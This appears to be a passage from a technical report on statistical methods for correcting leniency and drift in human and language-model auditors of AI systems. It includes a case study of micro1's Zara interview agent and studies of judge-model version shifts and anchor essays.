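Suppose an auditor marks 20 cases that the model gives a 95% chance of passing. Outfit is the average over these cases, with each pass counting as 0.053 and each fail as 19. One fail gives an outfit of 1.0, the expected value. Two fails give 1.95, which suggests erratic marking. No fails give 0.05, which suggests an auditor who isn't discriminating between cases, although 20 passes would happen by chance about a third of the time. A related statistic, infit, gives less weight to cases with a near-certain result, so one unexpected verdict affects it less.

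An auditor who is two logits too lenient with everything fits the model perfectly, so good fit doesn't mean that an auditor is right or even typical. The basic model also leaves out several ways auditors differ. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists some: one rater may be less consistent than another, may be harsher with some subjects, or may mark differently after seeing a run of good or bad work.

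Like the additive model, the Rasch model needs a connected panel, and its extra facets create new ways to break the connection. If auditor A marks only privacy criteria and auditor B marks only security criteria, analysts cannot tell a severe auditor from a hard set of criteria, even if both auditors assess every system. Software for fitting the model usually warns of disconnected subsets. The best response is to collect the missing results, such as by having B mark some privacy criteria. Failing that, analysts can report each subset separately or, if many systems were randomly assigned to the subsets, assume that the systems in each are equally good on average.

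### Does adjusting for leniency change the ranking?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings published by OpenAI. Fifteen trained human raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 model configurations, human writers and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

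Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale. On accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but mostly because scores of 7 were common. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence.

On the raw averages, the T5 model beat all the other models. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Rater 10 and others had marked one of these two models severely, so some upward correction makes sense.

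The new ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single model covering all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate one for each. Each model has its own zero, so comparing the sources requires an assumption that links the zeros, for example that raters were equally severe on average in each fit. But differences in rater severity were the reason for adjusting the ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

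A larger study of judge models, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), found no such reversals. It collected 110,571 model calls in which the judges repeatedly marked the same essays, taken from public collections in two languages. Adjusting for severity changed the leaderboard no more than random reshuffling could. This is consistent with leniency cancelling out of a ranking when every auditor marks everything. Severity still affected the level of the scores. A correlation stays the same if a judge takes a point off every essay, so the judges could differ in severity even though their correlations, all between 0.47 and 0.56, made them look interchangeable.

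### Language models on a scale set by people

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared nine language models with human raters of social media comments. People wrote the comments, so the study covers auditors but not the AI systems being audited. The human data cover 50,070 comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions, from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from these ratings. They then estimated the language models' severity on the same scale, using 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations.

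High scores in this study mean more hateful comments, so a "severe" rater is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, which makes them stricter auditors in this report's terms, where high scores are good. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be slower to flag comments (a correlation of 0.52).

Reversing the order of the questions in the prompt also shifted the models' standards. The largest shift, for GPT-OSS 120B, cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by a factor of 1.84, or 0.61 logits. That would turn a 50% chance into 35%. The shift was significant for the four least capable of the nine models. The same judge model may therefore be a different auditor when its prompt is reworded.

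Sachdeva and Boudol also showed why agreement is a poor test of a grading scale. The models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet the thresholds for that question were out of order. A single severity figure per model was also not enough, since 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question needed a significant correction. The models were less willing than their overall severity predicted to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence, and more willing to apply the general label of hate speech.

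### Disagreement that leniency doesn't explain

Correcting for leniency doesn't show whether auditors struggle with the same cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 17 small open-weight language models had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and dimension, they averaged the absolute gaps between actual and expected ratings, and called the result residual hardness. It is high when a panel's ratings remain scattered or surprising after the Rasch model has accounted for quality, severity and the dimension.

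The two panels' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values had a correlation of only 0.15. Weak judge models explain part of the low correlation for quality but little of the one for hardness. When Cong and colleagues compared the experts with only the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for hardness it was still 0.09.

The panels differed most on consistency, which is whether the summary matches the facts in the article. With each panel's median as the cut-off, 74.7% of cases were hard for the model panel on this dimension, compared with 50.8% for the human panel. On coherence, the figures were 34.8% for the models and 57.3% for the humans. A correction for leniency shifts all of a judge's marks on a dimension together, so it can't fix unreliable marks on particular cases. Another kind of auditor needs to review those cases.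 Low hardness doesn't guarantee accuracy, because residuals are also small when all the members of a panel make the same mistake.

### When each auditor gives only a few verdicts

Models with a separate leniency for every auditor can exaggerate differences between systems if each auditor has given few verdicts. Suppose 200 human reviewers each give one verdict on an old version of a system and one on a new version. Of these reviewers, 100 give both versions the same verdict, 73 fail the old version and pass the new one, and 27 do the opposite.

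When a reviewer's verdict differs between the two versions, the odds that it changed from fail to pass depend only on how much the system improved, because the reviewer's leniency cancels. With 73 changes from fail to pass for every 27 from pass to fail, the improvement is log(73/27), or about 1 logit. A standard logit model with one leniency term per reviewer gives 2 logits, because it has to estimate each reviewer's leniency from only two verdicts. For a reviewer with one pass and one fail, the best-fitting leniency puts the two versions' pass probabilities at equal distances either side of 50%. The model then fits the observed changes best with probabilities of 73% for the new version and 27% for the old one, which are 2 logits apart. A reader would conclude that a system with a 50% pass rate had reached 88%, when the right figure is 73%. Adding more reviewers does not help, because each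 one adds another leniency to estimate.

The model overstates the differences less when each reviewer gives more verdicts. If each reviewer assesses *L* versions once, it overstates them by a factor of roughly *L*/(*L* − 1), which is 2 for two versions and 1.11 for ten. The cleanest remedy is conditional logit, which compares only results from reviewers with the same number of passes, as the calculation with 73 and 27 did. This works because, under the Rasch model, once we know how many passes a reviewer gave, knowing which versions passed tells us nothing more about that reviewer's leniency. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores. The drawback of conditional logit is that it drops reviewers who passed everything or failed everything.

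Analysts can also treat leniencies as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treated the severity of ten judge models this way. The method pulls extreme estimates towards the average and gives a finite leniency even to an auditor who has never failed anything. But it usually assumes that leniency is unrelated to the quality of the systems an auditor receives, which is false if developers of weak systems seek out lenient auditors. A third option is to penalise extreme estimates directly, which also keeps them finite.

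### How much of the variation comes from auditors?

The Rasch model estimates each auditor's leniency. Generalizability theory, also from educational measurement, treats the auditors as a sample from a larger pool and measures how much scores depend on which auditors are chosen. It divides the variance of scores among systems, auditors, tasks, occasions and their combinations. The table gives invented variances, in squared points, for a single mark on a scale from 0 to 100.

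| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Systems differ in quality | 100 |
| Auditors differ in leniency | 36 |
| Tasks differ in difficulty | 40 |
| Occasions differ for all systems | 4 |
| Some auditors favour some systems | 16 |
| Some systems suit some tasks | 80 |
| Some systems do better on some occasions | 4 |
| Everything else | 240 |

Only the first row is about system quality, and it makes up 100 of a total of 520, or 19%. Averaging over more auditors, tasks or occasions shrinks the other rows. With one auditor, 20 tasks and one occasion, the variance of the error in a system's average is:

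36 + 40/20 + 4 + 16 + 80/20 + 4 + 240/20 = 78

The share of variance that reflects quality is then 100/(100 + 78), or 56%. When the systems being ranked all face the same auditor, tasks and occasion, the first three terms cancel, so the error variance falls to 36 and the share rises to 74%.

An organisation that can afford four times as many marks could add tasks or auditors.

| Design | Marks per system | Share due to quality, for the level | Share due to quality, for the ranking |
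|---|---|---|---|
| 1 auditor, 20 tasks | 20 | 56% | 74% |
| 1 auditor, 80 tasks | 80 | 61% | 81% |
| 4 auditors, the same 20 tasks | 80 | 77% | 87% |

With these variances, adding three auditors helps far more than adding 60 tasks, because more tasks would not reduce the 36 points of variance from the single auditor's leniency. If the auditors were nearly identical and the tasks varied widely, adding the tasks would help more.

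Generalizability theory usually works with raw scores, so ceilings affect it too. If every system passes nearly all its cases, the variance between auditors will be small even when their standards differ widely, and it will grow when the same auditors receive harder cases.

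## What did the method find on one deployed AI agent?

Zhang and Esposito applied the two-way model to Zara, an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video. Its developer, micro1, recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work. micro1's job records imply that Zara carried out between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week during the study. Three human auditors watched recordings of real interviews and scored them. The scoring form covered faults such as long pauses and frozen video, so the study concerns one firm's quality ratings, not safety. The paper, dated October 2026, is a preliminary draft open for comments.

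The authors have ties to micro1. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) used data from micro1's platform, and micro1's page for that paper lists Esposito as the firm's chief economist and gives Zhang's affiliation as Harvard University. Tech Policy Press also gives Esposito that title. Both men co-wrote *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with micro1's founder, Ali Ansari. That paper argues that AI will keep needing human evaluators however good it gets. micro1's product page for Zara quotes Esposito as a satisfied candidate.

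The firm also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It sells human-made data for training and evaluating AI, according to Ámbito's *Ali Ansari y Micro1*. In *The AI Scaling Bottleneck*, Kaur (2026), a sales director at the firm, recommends continuous monitoring and controls on reviewer drift. Such a company benefits if Zara improved and if evaluations go out of date quickly. The working paper names micro1 but doesn't give the authors' positions. But Zhang and Esposito report some unflattering results, including a rise in serious failures after a major update, and they don't claim that evaluation made the agent better.

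### The recordings and the reviewers

The reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of interviews from late March to late August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. The main trends exclude the last batch because it was incomplete, with only 35 recordings.

The form had nine families of criteria: conversation structure, interruption handling, latency (how long the agent takes to reply), speech pacing, coherence, synchronisation of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and interview outcome. An interview's score for each family is the share of that family's items it passed. Zhang and Esposito average the nine scores into a stability index, expressed in standard deviations (SD) across all the recordings the reviewers scored. Reviewers also rated their overall impression from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a session that cut out.

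Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch and worked alone until reviewer B joined for the batch of 21 May. B then scored roughly half of each batch. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all from the batch of 21 May. Because A and B watched different recordings from the same batches, comparing their scores assumes that neither received harder interviews.

A is also the only reviewer who worked both before and after 21 May, so the estimated change from spring to summer depends on A's scores. B's scores help show how the agent changed, but only for the period after B arrived.

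### From noisy batches to a moving level

The analysis first uses a regression to estimate a level for each batch and a severity for each reviewer, with reviewer A as the reference. This regression makes no assumption about how the level changes from one batch to the next.

Each estimate is noisy because a batch contains only a few hundred recordings at most. The second stage smooths the estimates with two equations:

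estimated level = true level + sampling error

next true level = current true level + random movement

The random movement averages zero and has a variance of *q* per week. Zhang and Esposito choose the value of *q* that makes the estimated levels most likely. If *q* were zero, the smoothed path would be a flat line, and if it were very large, smoothing would change almost nothing.

Suppose the current estimate is 0.20 SD and a batch two weeks later gives 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.10. The study puts typical movement in one week at 0.075 SD. The variance of the older estimate therefore grows over the two weeks from 0.0100 to 0.0213:

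0.0100 + 2 × 0.075² = 0.0213

The new reading has a variance of 0.0100, so it gets 0.0213/(0.0213 + 0.0100), or 68%, of the weight, and the updated estimate is 0.34. The full procedure also uses later batches to revise the estimates for earlier ones, and it allows for the error that batches share because they rely on the same estimate of B's severity. Including that shared error only changed the estimated rise over the whole study from 0.54 SD to 0.53 SD.

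### Stricter on the index, more lenient on serious failures

Reviewer B's index scores were 0.79 SD lower than reviewer A's for the same batches, with a standard error of 0.05. The batch a recording came from explains only 1.4% of the variance in the index, while batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

The 1.4% understates how much the agent changed, because B's low scores held down the raw batch averages just as the agent was improving. After adjustment, the batch levels have a standard deviation of 0.20, compared with 0.89 for individual recordings, so the agent's changes account for roughly 5% of the variance, including some sampling error. Scores still depended more on the reviewer than on the fortnight.

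B was more lenient about critical failures, however, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for A. Part of this gap arises because only A scored batches in the spring, when failures were rising. In the batches both scored, B's rate was 2.2 percentage points lower.

The gap also varied by family of criteria. B's scores were 1.40 SD below A's on latency but only 0.13 SD below on conversation structure. The two reviewers also disagreed on speech pacing and audio quality, but agreed on synchronisation, freezes and interruptions. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ most when they judge a matter of degree, such as whether a pause is too long, and least when they only have to notice an event, such as a frozen picture.

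A ceiling effect could explain some of the agreement, since 99% of recordings got full marks for freezes, which left a strict reviewer little to mark down. But 98% also got full marks for speech pacing, and the reviewers disagreed there. Either way, applying the same correction for B's severity to every family would make some families' scores less accurate, so Zhang and Esposito estimate B's severity separately for each family.

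### The improvement that the raw averages hid

The table gives the average change per month, with standard errors in brackets.

| Measure | Raw average | Adjusted for reviewers | Reviewer A's scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index (SD) | +0.002 (0.027) | +0.102 (0.021) | +0.124 (0.023) |
| Critical failures (percentage points) | −1.16 (0.45) | −0.78 (0.45) | −0.97 (0.57) |
| Overall impression (SD) | +0.059 (0.034) | +0.034 (0.033) | +0.037 (0.041) |

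The raw index was flat, but the smoothed, adjusted index rose by 0.53 SD (standard error 0.07), from 0.05 SD on 29 March to 0.58 SD on 10 August.

From 9 May, when A was still working alone, to 10 August, the adjusted level rose by 0.48 SD, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD. B's arrival accounts for the difference. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the August batch, or 43%, which lowered the raw average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD.

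For critical failures, the same change of reviewers made the improvement look larger than it was, because B flagged fewer of them. The raw rate fell by 1.16 percentage points a month and the adjusted rate by 0.78. With so few batches, the adjusted fall could easily be chance (p = 0.19). The smoothed rate also rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May before falling to 2.5% by August, which a straight-line trend doesn't show.

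Conversation structure improved most clearly. The adjusted share of interviews with a fault in this family fell from 63% to 23%, and only this family's trend remained statistically significant after the strictest correction for testing nine families at once. Adjusting for severity made little difference to this result because A and B scored the family almost alike. Interruption handling, speech pacing, coherence and freezes showed no clear change.

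### Was the gap between the reviewers constant?

The stable-auditor assumption implies the same gap in every batch, so Zhang and Esposito calculated it separately for each of the nine batches that A and B shared. B was lower every time, by 0.53 to 0.90 SD. To test whether chance could explain this variation, they took each gap's distance from the pooled gap, divided it by its standard error, squared the results, and added them up. If the true gap were constant, the total would average 8. The observed total was 19.0, which would be unusual by chance (p = 0.015).

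The variation is too small to change the trend over several months, but it can distort a single batch. On 1 June, B scored about half of the recordings, and B's scores were only 0.53 SD below A's. Adding 0.79 SD to B's scores therefore puts the batch about 0.13 SD above the level that A's scores imply. Because of such distortions, Zhang and Esposito don't rely on the level of any one batch.

A constant gap fits the critical failure rates less well. B's rate was 7.2 points below A's in the first shared batch and 6.1 points below on 17 June, but from mid-July the two rates were never more than 0.6 points apart. The reviewers may have come to agree, or failures may have become too rare to reveal a difference. Either way, applying the average gap of 2.2 points to the later batches probably makes their adjusted failure rates about a point too high.

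Using A's scores alone avoids the problem of a varying gap. They rose by 0.124 SD a month, slightly more than the adjusted index. This helps check the correction for B but doesn't independently confirm that the agent improved, because the adjusted trend also depends on A to connect spring with summer. If B took the harder interviews from 21 May onwards, A's scores would have risen even if the agent hadn't improved, and both trends would be too steep.

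### How quickly did the ratings go out of date?

The estimate of *q* also shows how quickly old ratings lose their value. The index typically moved by 0.075 SD in one week (95% interval 0.041 to 0.142). Some of this movement could have come from micro1's own updates, which changed the live agent's behaviour on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. When Zhang and Esposito let the level jump freely at these updates, the estimate for the remaining weeks was slightly higher, at 0.086 SD (0.041 to 0.180). Most of the movement therefore happened when the firm's records showed no update.

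They used this figure to ask how long the last ratings would remain informative if the firm stopped evaluating and made no more updates. After *h* weeks, the variance of the estimate is *P* + *qh*, where *P* is its variance at the last batch. Zhang and Esposito set the horizon at the point where the standard deviation of the forecast equals *D*, the size of a change the firm would care about:

*h* = (*D*² − *P*)/*q*

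The paper sets *D* to 0.20 SD, the rise in the index around the April update, the largest of the three. *q* is 0.086², or 0.0074, and the published forecasts imply that *P* is about 0.003. The horizon is therefore (0.040 − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks. By then, if the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the agent is better or worse than the last estimate by at least as much as the April rise.

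The 95% interval for *q* gives a horizon of 1 to 21 weeks if *D* is known exactly. But the April rise has a standard error of 0.07, and moving *D* up or down by that amount changes the central estimate to about nine weeks or about two weeks. Zhang and Esposito warn that the true uncertainty is larger because the comparison uses only four batches.

The five-week figure also depends heavily on one jump. The largest shift in the index came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, about seven weeks after the April update, and no logged change to the live agent explains it. If the level can also jump freely in late May, the estimated weekly movement falls to zero, although the interval still extends to 0.151 SD. The index seems to have moved in a few jumps, so an old rating might stay accurate for months or suddenly become wrong.

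The same model gives an approximate best interval between evaluations:

*h*\* = √(2*c*/(*κq*))

Here *c* is the cost of a batch and *κ* is the firm's cost of acting on an uncertain estimate. If *q* is four times as large, the firm should evaluate twice as often. Zhang and Esposito could not observe *c* or *κ*, so they don't say whether a fortnight was the right interval for Zara.

### What else could explain the rise?

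The mix of applicants changed during the study. Software and engineering roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and referrals fell from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. The recordings include no information about the job or the applicant, so Zhang and Esposito could not adjust for either change. Applicants with better equipment or faster connections, for example, could have raised the scores without any change in the agent.

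The pattern across families is some evidence against this. The April update removed several hundred lines from the agent's prompt and rewrote a component of its speech system. Conversation structure and synchronisation improved over the following weeks, while families the engineers had not worked on stayed flat. But Zhang and Esposito matched the updates to the improvements afterwards, and some of the flat families had little room to improve, since 99% of recordings already had full marks for coherence.

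The reviewers' standards may also have changed. The jump in the index came just after B and C joined, when the team might have discussed how to apply the form. If A alone had become more generous then, the gap between A and B should have widened, but it narrowed from 0.66 SD on 21 May to 0.53 on 1 June. Zhang and Esposito have to assume that A and B did not both become more generous by the same amount, which would have left the gap unchanged and made the agent appear to improve.

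A fault in the recording system makes the critical failures harder to interpret. In August, engineers noted that when an applicant lost the connection and rejoined, a second recording had overwritten the first. A reviewer watching the damaged file could report a failure the applicant never experienced. Synchronisation problems make up 73% of critical failures, and the damage could easily look like one. The change log doesn't show when the fault began, so nobody can say how much of the spring peak it caused.

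The index can also miss problems that reviewers notice. Before releasing changes, micro1 tried them on a test version of Zara, and one reviewer scored almost all of its recordings. Between the spring and a low point in early summer, the test version's average impression score fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but its index fell only from 0.02 to −0.11 SD because the checklist did not cover what the reviewer disliked. The live agent's index rose during the study, but its adjusted impression score did not clearly improve, so the rise is evidence only about the faults on the checklist, not about every aspect of an interview.

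### Did applicants complain less?

Support tickets give some evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers or the recordings. From 5 May to 17 September, Zhang and Esposito compared the number of tickets about interviews with the number about technical issues on the same support system. The technical tickets serve as a control because a change in traffic or in how staff handle tickets should affect both categories.

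Interview tickets rose by about 4% a month, an increase that chance could explain. Technical tickets grew faster, so the ratio of interview to technical tickets fell by 10% a month (2.7 standard errors from zero). Interview tickets also fell by 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews (2.2 standard errors from zero).

The result depends on the dates compared. If the comparison stops on 31 August, a week after the last batch of ratings, the falls are 8% and 4% a month, or 1.8 and 0.9 standard errors from zero. The result also depends on the choice of control, which may include some of Zara's own faults because an applicant whose video froze might file the complaint as a technical issue.

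Zhang and Esposito also split the period at five different dates, and each time the index was higher and the ticket ratio lower after the split. Because both were moving fairly steadily, any split would show this pattern, even if the two trends had different causes. The ticket data also start too late to test the ratings from March and April. They support the direction of the summer improvement but are weak evidence of its size.

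Even if the agent improved, the data could not show that the evaluations caused it, because micro1 evaluated the whole service throughout and had no unevaluated part for comparison. The reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month. September had 428 fewer interview tickets than expected from the May ratio. Assuming each complaint costs the firm $100, the evaluations would pay for themselves if they caused about 18% of that reduction. However, the average reduction from June to September was much smaller, and no entry in the change log mentions an evaluation finding. To measure the programme's effect, Zhang and Esposito recommend that firms make planned changes to how intensively they evaluate, and that they record which finding led to each repair.

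## Do auditors keep the same standard from round to round?

An auditor's standard drifts if their leniency changes between rounds. Drift can be relative, when one auditor's standard changes and another's doesn't, or common, when all auditors' standards change by the same amount. Overlap between auditors reveals only relative drift. Zhang and Esposito found that the gap between Zara's two main reviewers varied somewhat, but no test of that gap could show whether both reviewers' standards had moved together.

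### Why overlap can't reveal common drift

Suppose that leniency can change in every round:

resultᵢⱼₜ = qᵢₜ + λⱼₜ + noise

Here qᵢₜ is the quality of system *i* in round *t*, and λⱼₜ is the leniency of auditor *j* in that round. Now choose any number cₜ for each round. Add it to the quality of every system in that round, and subtract it from the leniency of every auditor:

(qᵢₜ + cₜ) + (λⱼₜ − cₜ) = qᵢₜ + λⱼₜ

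Every result stays the same, whatever values we choose for cₜ. We therefore can't tell from the results whether every system improved by 5 points or every auditor became 5 points more lenient. Adding auditors, systems or test cases doesn't help, because cₜ cancels in each result separately.

It also cancels when we subtract one auditor's leniency from another's in the same round, so overlap identifies the gap between the two auditors in each round and any change in that gap. For example, suppose A and B both assess a developer's current system in two rounds.

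| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 70 | 78 |
| Auditor B | 57 | 68 |
| Gap | 13 | 10 |

Ignoring noise, B has become 3 points more lenient relative to A. If A's standard is unchanged, the system improved by 8 points. If B's is unchanged, A became 3 points more severe and the system improved by 11. If the system did not improve at all, A became 8 points more lenient and B became 11 points more lenient.

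Common drift matters less when there are many auditors whose standards move independently. If the movement in each auditor's standard between rounds has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average movement of ten such auditors has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. But auditors who attend the same training or adopt the same rubric tend to move together, and averaging doesn't remove a shared movement. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea used the same judge model in their joint test, so an update to that model could have shifted both institutes' scores.

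### Measuring drift with an anchor

An anchor is an unchanged system, or a fixed set of recorded outputs, that an auditor assesses again in each round. Suppose one auditor gives these scores:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Anchor | 60 | 54 | −6 |

The anchor is the same in both rounds, so its 6-point fall comes from the auditor. The live system fell by only 2 points, so it improved by 4:

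(68 − 70) − (54 − 60) = 4

The anchor works because its quality must be equal in the two rounds. Adding c₁ to every quality in round 1 now requires adding c₁ to every quality in round 2, so c₁ cancels out of any change in quality between them. The only remaining choice is the reference auditor. The anchor therefore connects rounds that would otherwise form separate groups in the panel.

In principle, only one auditor needs to assess the anchor. If A assesses it in both rounds, and A and B both assess the same live system in each round, B's drift can be calculated from A's by subtraction. But a single anchor gives a noisy estimate. If each result has noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 4-point improvement has a standard error of 6. Ten anchors would reduce that to about 4.4, with almost all the remaining noise coming from the live system's two scores.

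School testing uses the same approach. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* rescored the first year's papers from a statewide exam to adjust for changes in the markers, then put the second year's scores on the first year's scale.

### What an anchor can miss

Rescoring recorded outputs tests only how an auditor scores. If the auditor has learned to write prompts that draw out worse behaviour, the live system's results will fall while the marks for old transcripts stay the same. To test for that kind of drift, the auditor has to write new prompts for a working copy of an old system. If a vendor hosts the model, this is possible only if the vendor hasn't updated or withdrawn it.

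Auditors may also recognise an anchor. People who remember giving a transcript 60 may give it 60 again even if their standard has changed, and people who know they are being checked may take more care. A published anchor may also be in a judge model's training data. Organisers can reduce these risks by keeping anchors private and mixing them unlabelled with new material. They can also replace a few anchors in each round, as long as enough old ones remain to link the rounds.

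Finally, the subtraction assumes that the auditor's standard changed by the same amount for the anchor and the live system. An old chatbot may be a poor anchor for a new agent that can send emails and spend money. If an auditor has become stricter about unauthorised payments, the scores on the chatbot's transcripts won't show it.

### How much do updates change a judge model?

Judge models give the clearest measurements of drift because researchers can have two versions mark exactly the same material. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint from August 2026, the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli had 12 judge models mark 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for a national exam, with marks from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Each judge marked each essay three times. (One judge marked only the Brazilian essays, because its provider withdrew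 access partway through the study.)

The judges differed widely in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient, averaging 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, averaging 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread among 11 judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Measured by standard deviation, the judges varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people. This is a fairer comparison, because setting the extremes of 11 judges against the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast.

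Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. The first four pairs are successive versions in one product line, and the last pair comes from two generations of Meta's models.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
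| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To check whether chance could produce such shifts, Sunkavalli randomly reversed the signs of the differences between versions many times and recorded the largest shift each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these maximums. Their direction was not predictable, because one Sonnet update made the judge more lenient and the next made it much more severe. An updated judge model therefore counts as a new auditor on a panel. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, for example, would have seen its pupils' average score fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed.

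All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so a change in its software could explain part of a shift in their marks. The cause doesn't affect how to correct the shift, because the marks move either way.

### Two null results

Sunkavalli had registered a prediction that updates would cause "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with human marks stays about the same. The data refuted this. Agreement clearly changed too in four of the five pairs, and the result for the fifth was inconclusive. An organisation that tracks agreement would therefore often notice an update, but agreement doesn't show how far the marks have moved or in which direction. Tracking agreement is also a less efficient way to detect a change. With 20 essays, it would detect the 133-point shift 77% of the time.

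The other null result is Sunkavalli's, mentioned earlier. Correcting for severity did not change the judges' ranking by more than chance could. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, but the test could not have detected a difference smaller than about 0.11, so modest effects on the ranking remain possible.

### How many anchor essays are enough?

Sunkavalli tested two uses of anchor essays, neither of which was in the registered plan. The first was a monitor: the old and new versions mark the same essays, and the monitor tests whether the average difference between their marks is zero. With 20 essays, it detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time and gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays.

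The difference between two versions' marks on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. Even at 47 points, an average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10.5 points (47/√20), so a 19-point shift is less than two standard errors from zero. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors from zero. An organisation should therefore choose the number of anchors according to the smallest shift that would affect its decisions.

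The second use was to align a judge's marks with human marks. This depends on the level of the marks as well as how they change, so the anchors need human marks too. The table gives the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the human mark, averaged over the judges) on essays outside the anchor set.

| Correction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference, 10 anchors | 167 |
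| Subtract the average difference, 30 anchors | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference, 100 anchors | 160 |
| Fit a straight line, 100 anchors | 154 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 30 essays. The remaining error is large because the judges and the human markers disagreed about particular essays, which a single correction can't fix. Some of the error also comes from mistakes in the human marks, which were taken from online essay-correction platforms.

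The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, taking the human marks as correct. Subtracting its average difference from the human marks, estimated from 100 anchors, cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

Anchors were much better at correcting for a change of version. With 100 anchors for each version, the false 133-point fall shrank to 0.1 points on average, and the error was less than 13 points in 95% of simulated corrections.

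However, a correction estimated on one kind of material may not work on another. Between the Brazilian and English essays, the judges' severity changed by up to 0.84 standard deviations of the human marks, and Sunkavalli considered the change significant for 5 of the 11 judges. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to the human marks. On another set, the pattern was mostly reversed. In either case, an anchor set of weak essays would give the wrong correction for strong ones.

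Essay scoring differs from safety auditing because the judges marked finished texts against a fixed rubric and didn't have to elicit anything. They also replied with short lists of marks, without reasoning first. Audits for rare failures will usually need many more anchors. Suppose an update makes a judge model fail 3% of the records it used to pass and changes nothing else. A monitor with 20 of those records would show no change about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), even though the reported failure rate might have doubled. Cost need not be a barrier to checking, since the model calls for the whole essay study cost about $460.

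### Can earlier work make the same model more lenient?

A judge model's standard can shift even when nobody updates the model. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested whether models that check step-by-step solutions to maths problems become more lenient when their context (the text in front of them) already shows them checking and then repairing a different solution.

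Three open-weight models checked 465 solutions that human annotators had verified as correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. The request to check the solution was identical, character for character, in every condition, and only the earlier exchange differed. Each model checked each solution eight times, and the whole experiment was run with each of five wordings of the request.

The most important control was an earlier exchange of similar length that had nothing to do with auditing. The table shows the results for the main wording, with changes in percentage points.

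| Model | False alarms with no earlier exchange | Change after an unrelated exchange | Further change when the exchange was an audit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | +1.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −0.3 | −8.8 |

False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the unrelated exchange. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the earlier job lowered false alarms more than an explicit instruction to be lenient did. The instruction lowered them by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

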